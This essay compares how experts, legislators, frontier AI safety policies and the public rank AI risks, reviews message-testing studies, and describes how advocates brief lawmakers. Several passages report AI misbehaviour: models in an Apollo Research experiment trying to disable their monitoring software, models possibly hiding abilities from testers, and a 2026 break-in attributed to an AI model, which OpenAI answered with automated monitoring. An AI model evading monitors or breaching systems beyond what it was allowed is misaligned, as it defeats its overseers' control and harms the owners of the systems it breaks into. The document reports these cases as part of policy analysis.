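METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. The current policies of all three leading companies cover weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "harmful manipulation" such as election interference, and loss of control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the same three kinds of misuse and adds automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

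Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can do the work of the few specialists who can design a new weapon that might do as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic's other thresholds concern misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, including AI research.

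None of the three companies has a category for lost jobs or harm to children. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Mass unemployment would probably fail the last test, since it would build up over years and governments could respond to it. The companies have other policies for other harms, so they may still address subjects that these documents omit.

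The law has shaped the lists as well. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy rules in California and the European Union, while its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach, tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Company frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. So when a company and a statute name the same risks, they have not done so independently.

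Short lists of this kind may also miss risks that nobody has thought of yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

### What the public mentions

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 960 American adults. When participants explained their opinion of generative AI's impact, the harm they mentioned most was job losses (12.8%), followed by environmental damage (11.6%) and a loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). More than two-fifths of the explanations were entirely positive.

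The researchers then described an everyday task involving a fictional chatbot called Waso, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and asked half the participants to imagine what could go wrong. They mostly thought of the chatbot giving made-up or poor answers, and rarely of somebody using it maliciously, although malicious use is common in public reports of AI incidents. This is partly because most of the scenarios cast the participant as the user, and few people imagine themselves using a chatbot maliciously.

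The sample was also unusual, since 93% of participants already used generative AI. Li and colleagues asked about chatbots rather than future superintelligence, so their results do not show that Americans are unconcerned about extinction.

The public and the experts largely agree on who should deal with the risks. Nearly half of the public participants named regulators and government, and nearly half named AI companies. The expert Delphi panel also gave the most responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

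The table below compares the four lists. Unless otherwise noted, the experts' percentages are average estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. The public's percentages are shares of answers, so the two columns are not comparable. The legislators' column covers only the House roundtable and the 2023 Senate hearing, including what witnesses told the senators.

| Risk | Experts in Saeri and colleagues | Legislators and witnesses | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Public in Li and colleagues |
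|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 21.0%, in one category with cyberattacks | The main example in the Senate | All three | Rarely mentioned malicious use of any kind |
| Cyberattack | 21.0%, in one category with weapons | Many House members, because of Mythos | OpenAI and Google | Rarely mentioned malicious use of any kind |
| Loss of control | About 17%, as AI pursuing its own goals | Crane's question; brief remarks in the Senate | All three, though much of OpenAI's scale is "exploratory" | Not a leading worry |
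| Self-improvement | No separate category; part of dangerous capabilities (21.5%) | Not prominent | All three | Not a leading worry |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | Not prominent | No separate category | Not a leading worry |
| Jobs | 11% even with new safeguards, together with inequality | Romney, briefly, in the Senate | No category | 12.8%, the most common worry |
| Children | No separate category; partly under toxic content | Not prominent | No category | Not a leading worry |
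| False information | 12.8% | Forged media, in the Senate | OpenAI and Google, as deliberate manipulation | 26.7% expected made-up answers in an everyday task |

The gap between experts and everyone else is widest on the concentration of power. It came second among the experts' top concerns, but it was not prominent at either meeting, and none of the three companies has a category for it. Anthropic comes closest, warning that automated research could disrupt the global balance of power and recommending controls to stop even a company's own chief executive from bypassing the rules on using its models. A company can hardly test before a release whether it will itself become too powerful, and it has little incentive to try.

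### Why weapons come first in a legislature

Legislators talk much more about weapons than about loss of control, and differences in expert estimates cannot explain why. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, with an uncertainty range of 15.1% to 27.5%, and at about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals, which falls within that range. The better explanation is that an attack with an AI-designed weapon has a culprit, a precedent and an agency already in charge, while loss of control had none of these until 2026.

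Legislators can oppose terrorists who use chatbots to make pathogens more easily than they can act on the risk of an AI system escaping its operators' control. Such a terrorist is already a criminal, no lobbyist will defend him, and a senator can oppose him without deciding whether a machine can have goals. When an AI system escapes control, the obvious party to blame is the company that built it. Before 2026, a legislator who wanted to act on that risk had to accuse a large American employer of negligence over something that had not happened.

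Allen's testimony drew precedents from biological weapons and air power. During the Second World War, the American biological weapons programme employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make such weapons with only a handful of scientifically trained members. It failed but completed many of the steps. Allen argued that advances such as gene editing had since made the work cheaper and simpler. Similarly, he said terrorists had rarely been able to afford air power, but in 2016 the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in a single month during the battle for Mosul, about 100 of them to deliver explosives. A typical drone cost $650.

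Senators could follow this argument without knowing how an AI model works. It is less conclusive than it sounds, because Aum's failure also suggests that scientific knowledge is not enough to make a usable biological weapon. But it gave the senators real events to discuss, which warnings about loss of control could not yet do.

The committee that held the hearing also oversees the Department of Homeland Security, which already prepares for terrorist attacks and defends civilian computer networks. The committee's members could give an existing agency another duty. No agency was responsible for AI systems that resist their operators, so legislators would have had to create one or persuade an existing agency to take on an unfamiliar problem.

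Weapons risks are also easier to test for than loss of control. On OpenAI's scale for biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier when it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Researchers can test this by comparing novices with and without the model. For loss of control, a model reaches the second tier when it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, but such a model might also hide that ability from its testers. Anthropic similarly admits that it can give no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

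However, a law that deals only with misuse has a serious gap. The natural remedies for malicious customers are to make models refuse harmful requests and to check who is using them, but these do little about a model that causes harm inside the company during training or testing, before it has any customers.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

The Hugging Face break-in was hard to classify. Most lists treat cyberattacks as something people do with AI, but no person had chosen this target. The incident became a precedent for loss of control, with an identifiable victim and a company arguably at fault for failing to contain its own models.

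OpenAI treated the two risks as one problem in its response. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. This is weaker than a finding that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives that possibility and the break-in as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold.

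OpenAI also introduced automated monitoring of a model's internal activity and actions. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. This account comes from the company itself, which had every reason to look careful, but the precautions would make little sense if it feared only human hackers and not the model itself.

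Cyberattacks were already a prominent worry among legislators in April because of Mythos. The break-ins then let them take up loss of control as a security matter, as the House Democrats did in their August letter. A committee can investigate a break-in by asking who lost data, when the company found out and whom it told. Until September, legislators' growing concern about loss of control was largely about a new kind of cyberattack. That month, the warnings from Anthropic's staff led senators to talk openly about extinction.

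It is not known whether experts and the public have changed their ranking of the risks in the same way, because the Delphi panel and the chatbot survey both finished collecting answers in 2025, months before the break-ins.

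## Which ways of putting the risk persuade people?

Specialists' rankings of AI's dangers are a poor guide to what persuades other people. In October 2025, a group of Americans compared messages about AI and ranked those about extinction last, behind those about jobs and children. Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about other things. But in several other experiments, people became more worried about extinction after reading or hearing about it. Both findings can be true, because a message can change people's beliefs without being the one that would get them to sign a petition.

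### Jobs first, extinction last

The ranking comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues at the agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. They were looking for themes that would mobilise people behind AI regulation. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents said which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

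Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well, and their scores differed the least from one another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction drew modest interest. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and those about existential risk came last.

In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Their summary nevertheless calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", and Ben's *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a shared organisation to test AI messages, repeats the claim. Responses to other themes also varied by group. Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged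 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. A campaigner speaking to students or to retired conservatives should therefore not rely on the national average.

Each theme's average also depends on only three one-sentence messages. Without one low-scoring message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, the mental health theme's average would have risen to zero, exactly in the middle. Better-worded messages about extinction might also have scored higher, but that theme did poorly in most groups, so unlucky wording is a less likely explanation.

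Although jobs was the winning theme, a message about jobs can still lead few people to write to Congress. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What a best-and-worst score measures

The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A respondent sees a few messages at a time, picks the most and least compelling, and then does the same with another selection. Market researchers like the method because it makes people choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one by one tend to give nearly all of them high marks.

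In Seismic's test, each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. Each message therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person on average, and about 3,540 times in total.

The simplest score is the number of times people picked a message as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it:

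score = (best − worst) ÷ times shown

In an invented example, respondents pick a message about jobs as best 1,239 times and as worst 531 times. Its score is (1,239 − 531) ÷ 3,540, or +0.20. A message about extinction with the opposite counts would score −0.20, and a message picked as best and worst equally often would score zero.

These scores only measure how the messages compare with each other. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores across all 18 messages sum to zero, and some messages must finish below zero however good they are. The scores would be the same if every message made people twice as likely to sign a petition as they are now, or if none of them moved people much, as long as people still ranked them in the same order.

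MaxDiff ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Seismic did not ask respondents how likely they thought extinction was before and after the test, include a comparison group that saw no messages, or count signatures. The result is good evidence that a campaign with room for one message should choose jobs over extinction, at least for the wordings tested. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action", which a ranking cannot establish.

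### Reading about catastrophe does change beliefs

Researchers can detect a change in belief only by comparing people who saw a message with people who did not, or by questioning the same people twice. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made the first kind of comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

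The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, a small but fairly reliable change. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment the rise was 0.31, which could have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. They found no consistent evidence that the headlines made people less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts the attention of regulators and funders, who were not the people studied.

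A newer experiment, supported by the US National Science Foundation, used longer texts. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues asked Americans about AI before and after giving them a packet of articles to read (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). The analysis included 97 people who read a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence that the first change was real was overwhelming, but it doesn't show that the change was large.

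The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the outcome closest to what campaigners care about. For that topic and for safety testing, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the change in questions may explain some of the apparent loss of confidence in testing. They asked the same question about society both times.

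Hou and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to test humanlike language. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI. Some explanations described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others put the same facts in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Campaigners argue over whether to say that a model "wants" something, and this choice probably matters little, at least when people read the message only once.

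The Harvard event of 11 March 2026 tested much longer exposure to the argument. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares measured the effect and wrote up the results themselves.

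The survey question assumed that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

The size of the shift depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard or read a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average gain of 12 points. Estimates rose by 10 points among those with moderate exposure and by 3 among those with a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Two people are too few to show that experts find the argument weak, but the pattern among the rest suggests that talks like this shift estimates most among people who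 are new to the topic.

Even the newcomers had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, the audience's typical estimate was around 50%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, although the poll was anonymous. Respondents chose from seven ranges, some 20 points wide, so a small change of mind could count as a large one. Nobody has reported whether the effect lasted until the following week.

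A short argument persuades people much less when there is no speaker in the room. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts describes four "small and scrappy" surveys of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument and estimated again. In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

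One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity but actually about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, although it did poorly at raising their estimates. Asking people whether an argument is compelling is evidently a poor way to find out whether it has persuaded them, which is a problem for any message test that relies on such a question, including Seismic's.

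The first AI Impacts survey listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while seven raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, the estimates tended to go up. The first survey had only 40 participants, but voters will also hear counterarguments, at least from industry. A message that gains a point or two in an experiment without counterarguments might lose that gain in a campaign.

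### Why would people put extinction last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction ranks poorly. They say they inferred all three from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence for AI. Some of the available results are still relevant to these explanations.

An aversion to thinking about death is one explanation, but probably not the main one. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe. Yet messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, even though those weapons also kill people in large numbers. Stories about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots are especially painful reminders of death, and Trippenbach and colleagues still recommend using them because they caught the public's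 attention.

A study of fearful and hopeful articles gives another reason for doubt. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford with a grant from Lightspeed Grants, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first version focused on the danger, the second on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

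The fearful article raised readers' assessment of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% chose the highest of seven risk levels, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose the lowest level was a third of the control group's. Readers were frightened and believed the warning more, the opposite of what mortality avoidance predicts. They also found the fearful article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

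Fear had less of an advantage on policy questions. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Readers were more supportive if they thought regulation would work, and the hopeful article made it seem more effective. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest after the fearful article. Campaigners who want a pause may therefore need a different tone from those who want a regulator, but the evidence for this is limited because the study used only one article per tone, and the articles may have differed in other ways. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

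The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. In the legend of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to give one grain of rice for the first square and double the amount for each square after it, without realising that the last square alone will require more than nine quintillion grains. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who make the same mistake about AI will not see why self-improving systems could become dangerous so soon. That might well explain why scenarios of runaway progress feel unrealistic. It explains the ranking less convincingly, because AI would also have to improve quickly to take most people's jobs. In the AI Impacts surveys, an argument about speed was among the three that raised estimates of doom the most.

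The third explanation is the self-reference effect. People engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and jobs and children are familiar to everyone in a way that superintelligence is not. This explanation fits the results best. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why the 1983 television film *The Day After* could move the public on nuclear war. Many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But people without children ranked the messages about children second, so a direct personal stake can't fully explain the results either.

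A simpler possibility is that people think the everyday harms are more likely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact if they occurred. Someone who expects AI to eliminate jobs and doubts that it will kill everyone has a good reason to pick the message about jobs, without any psychological bias. If this is right, campaigners might do better to give evidence that catastrophe is plausible than to describe it in gentler words.

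### A real break-in worked better than famous names

The only tests conducted after the summer's incidents support that idea, though with little published detail. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they hear it, so researchers can see how they react to each sentence. Engagious held the first round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August.

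The first script moved from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to catastrophic risk. To justify worrying about catastrophe, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies building AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. The script also admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. Seismic's researchers had worried that such films make the danger look like fantasy, but when discussed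 alongside a real case, they seem to have given people a familiar way to talk about it.

Engagious changed several other things between the rounds. It dropped the claim that AI is "making people dumber", which had failed because users did not think it was true of themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. So the break-in may be only part of the reason for the better reception. News coverage is unlikely to explain the improvement, since most participants learned of the incident from the script.

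The summary does not give the number of participants or any dial scores, so readers cannot judge what "sizable" means. It also does not name a client or funder. Engagious calls its main script "pro-safety" and tested support for a ready-made list of six policies, which suggests a client with an interest in AI regulation, but this is a guess. A "techno-optimistic" script for the other side did badly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and did not accept that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. Engagious was looking for a message that would beat this script, so the other side would probably want to write its own.

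Participants supported the six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a way for companies to switch a system off in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but reluctantly accepted specific measures. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

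These reactions suggest that campaigns can win support for some policies without persuading people that extinction is possible, though advocates often try to do both at once. A voter who doubts that extinction is possible can still want companies to report break-ins. Belief in that possibility may be more necessary for policies with higher costs, such as a long pause, but Engagious did not test such a policy.

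In the AI Impacts surveys, the argument from expert opinion was also the worst of all the arguments at raising people's estimates, which surprised the researchers because campaigners use it constantly. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but the typical participant had started at 11%. A reader of the post suggested that this explains the result, since anyone who took the experts seriously would have had to lower their estimate.

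A study on a very different subject found a similar shift. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025), researchers told people that 58.2% of experts shared a belief that almost 95% of the participants already held. Among the 5,106 who remembered the figure correctly, the share who were certain that such life exists fell from 60.5% to 55.7%, and most of the difference moved to "probably exists". The same level of expert agreement reassures people who are more sceptical than the experts but gives people who already believe more strongly than the experts a reason to doubt.

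Insiders' warnings may still be useful. Conservatives who were unmoved by a chief executive's warning might have listened to someone who had resigned, as Jacob Coxon did a few weeks after the Engagious tests. But nobody has published a comparison of the two kinds of messenger.

### What people hear in "a 10% chance"

Axios observes that people outside the AI companies increasingly take a 10% chance of extinction as a safety alarm. How alarming it sounds depends partly on the listener's own estimate. Americans often give surprisingly high figures. In the AI Impacts surveys, the average was 24% and the median was 11%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, so an expert's 10% would be mildly reassuring to a person at the median.

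People probably don't have such numbers in mind before they are asked. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave substantially lower estimates when they had to press a button for a range of probabilities, perhaps because seeing buttons for less than 1% and for 1% to 5% made a low answer feel acceptable. The reader who explained the failure of expert opinion also remarked that the world would look quite different if the typical person seriously expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

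The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the forecasting tournament. Asked for a percentage, the typical respondent gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead, after showing them ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). The typical answer was 1 in 30 million.

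That is 600,000 times lower than 2%. The researchers had changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Either way, most respondents can't have had a firm estimate in mind. They probably thought that extinction from AI was possible but very unlikely, and looked for a number that sounded right on the scale in front of them, such as 2% among percentages or 1 in 30 million next to the odds of a lightning strike.

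People in a general audience will interpret a speaker's "10%" very differently. A listener who would have answered 15% will think the speaker is slightly less worried than they are, while one who is thinking of risks on the scale of lightning, such as 1 in 30 million, will hear a risk three million times higher. Polls that report the public's average p(doom) have the same weakness. When a campaigner tells a legislator that voters put the chance of extinction at 15%, a different questionnaire could have produced a figure close to zero.

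None of these experiments tested a statement like Hubinger's, in which someone at a company building the technology gave a percentage and a deadline. AI Impacts' readers saw a lower number attributed to experts in general. The speaker's responsibility for the danger may have alarmed people more than the percentage did, and the short deadline must have added to the alarm.

### Why the results look contradictory

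The tests disagree less once it is clear what each of them counted as success.

| Test | Audience | Basis for comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Messages against each other | Which message people would act on |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | A group that saw no headlines | Ratings of AI's risks and benefits |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" packet | 97 Americans | Same people before and after | Opinions of AI, including its effect on society |
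| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | A control group | Perceived risk and support for policies |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | Same people before and after | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Same people before and after | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups, size unknown | Two versions of a script | Reactions while listening |

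Reading about extinction on its own can raise people's estimates of the risk even if extinction comes last in Seismic's ranking. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved opinion by about a quarter of a point, and a change that small is compatible with almost any position in a ranking. The findings do conflict over action. Seismic's respondents said what would make them act, and in Johanna's study the fearful and hopeful articles slightly increased people's intention to read more about AI risk or raise it in conversation. Such intentions are easy to state, and neither result shows how many people acted on them.

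*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), from the political consultancy Blue Rose Research, combines experiments on more than a thousand online videos and measures how much each increased support for Democrats. Videos that attacked the economic unfairness of AI increased it most. One example warns that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) says that figure has no credible empirical basis. ITIF, a technology think tank, is hostile to the whole exercise, but it is right that an effective advertisement can be false. The results are also weak evidence of support for AI safety, since a voter could switch parties over job guarantees without wanting any rules for frontier models.

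The audiences differ just as much. Kestin and Soares's audience at Harvard already took extinction seriously, and the newcomers in it moved by 12 points after an hour. AI Impacts gave strangers a short text, which moved them by about one point. A television advertisement is unlikely to have the effect of the Harvard evening, but a briefing for a single legislator is probably closer to it.

Seismic also ran its test nine months before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so it could not test messages about the break-in. Public opinion may have changed since, but broad polls are weak evidence that it has. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of Americans wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast. Blue Rose had already found 57% by March, before any of the break-ins became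 public.

Only Engagious tested a catastrophe message that included a real incident, and it did not compare that message with one about jobs. Its script began with jobs and children, moved on to the break-in, and then raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. This order matches Seismic's ranking and uses the new evidence. But Engagious's researchers had expected from the start that present-day worries should come first, and they never tested the reverse order.

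## How do advocates brief a legislator?

Advocates can explain far more in a briefing, which lasts up to an hour, than in the sentence or two that voters read in a message test. They can also answer the legislator's questions, and they end by asking for something. García Martínez describes in unusual detail how ControlAI handles these meetings. By May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 politicians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

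### Getting the meeting

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for members who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others as well. More of them accepted a briefing than she had expected, and she thinks this was because 45 minutes with her saved them the research. MPs have few staff, some peers have none, and hardly any office had somebody who knew much about AI. Members also liked being able to ask "silly questions". Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

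She sent repeated reminders because she assumed that people who didn't reply usually had too much email. Nobody got angry, and some people thanked her. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask whether a colleague might also be interested, and these referrals later became one of the campaign's main sources of new meetings.

She also held eight meetings with staff alone. These are good for trying out new arguments because staffers ask more questions and admit when they haven't understood. She keeps about 80% of her pitch fixed and experiments with the rest. She also notices when the politician writes something down, since a note taken just after she makes a point suggests that it made an impression.

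In her 2026 follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that a lawmaker's party mattered less than she had expected. She found that it mattered more whether the lawmaker had studied computer science, had worked on a problem such as climate change that also requires countries to cooperate, or had a child in the technology industry.

### Names first, explanation second

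García Martínez begins by showing members the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 and its list of signatories. If she simply said that AI poses an extinction risk, they would ask how, and she, an adviser from a small campaign group, would have to prove an astonishing claim on her own authority. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members read down the page, sometimes remarking, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She tells them that she too was surprised to see the people building the technology on the list and wondered what was worrying them, which leads into an explanation of how AI works.

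Appeals to authority did badly in the message tests, but the names serve a more modest purpose in a briefing. They show a busy politician that the subject is respectable enough to deserve half an hour, and advocates then have to persuade the politician with their explanation.

The names are also weaker evidence of support for ControlAI's position than a listener might assume. The 2023 statement does not call for any law, and neither Sam Altman nor Dario Amodei signed the later call for the prohibition on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. An earlier version of California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* stated that Hinton and Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign, and the article now carries a correction. The campaign's page mentions them as signatories of the 2023 statement.

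After the names, advocates use the slogan that AI is "grown, not built" to correct a particular misunderstanding. Replying to a reader, García Martínez writes that some people assume an AI system behaves as it does because an engineer programmed it to. Anyone who believes this will think the solution to a deceptive model is to fire the engineer. A story about a model resisting shutdown won't make sense to them until they know that training produces behaviour nobody chose.

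Then she gives one piece of evidence. In 2025 this was usually an experiment in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had given models a goal and put them in situations where scheming would help them achieve it. Some models tried to disable what appeared to be the software monitoring them. The researchers designed the scenarios to find out whether this could happen, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. A briefer in late 2026 would probably choose the Hugging Face break-in, which no researcher staged.

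García Martínez also brings a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, to show that voters care. In it, 87% of respondents supported making developers prove their systems are safe before release. She brings press articles for the same purpose, and members often ask to keep them.

The advocate makes her request last, though she has learned to mention it early. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A member could go home "very aware" and still have no idea what to do. ControlAI asks members to sign a public statement of three short paragraphs. The first covers what the experts and chief executives said about extinction. In the second, signatories praise specialised AI for science and medicine but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the government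 to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour members can sign this as party policy, and Conservatives can sign it to hold Labour to its promise.

### A sample pitch

Put together in plain words, the main part of the briefing might sound like this:

> Thank you for seeing us. These are the people who signed a statement in 2023 saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for the research behind today's systems, and these three run the companies that are building them. I found that strange, so I wanted to know what they were afraid of. With ordinary software, an engineer writes every instruction. With AI, a company runs a huge amount of data through a program, and the program develops abilities that nobody wrote. The companies can't look inside a system and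 check what it will do. In one experiment, some systems tried, without being asked, to switch off the software that was watching them. You can't open a bridge in this country until engineers have shown that it will hold, and in our poll, 87% of people wanted the same kind of proof from AI companies. The government has promised binding rules for the most powerful systems. Would you sign this statement asking it to keep that promise?

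This takes about a minute and a half to read aloud, which leaves most of the meeting for questions.

American volunteers have a tighter version, *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which Torres (2026) offers for download. It draws on material from ControlAI and the campaign group PauseAI, and divides a 30-minute meeting into two minutes of introductions, five on who is concerned, seven on how AI works, eight on solutions, and eight for questions and the request. It credits some of its advice to "140+ congressional briefings", although García Martínez held those meetings in the UK.

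### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

The bridge in the pitch stands for a longer argument, which García Martínez sets out formally. In slightly different words:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk industries.
2. High-risk industries have to meet strict safety standards.
3. Therefore, AI should have to meet strict safety standards.

She uses familiar examples. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its maximum expected load. A drug company must complete several phases of trials before a regulator approves its product, and an aircraft manufacturer must stress-test every component before an aviation authority certifies the plane. She warns that a member who knows about bridges may want to discuss them for the rest of the meeting.

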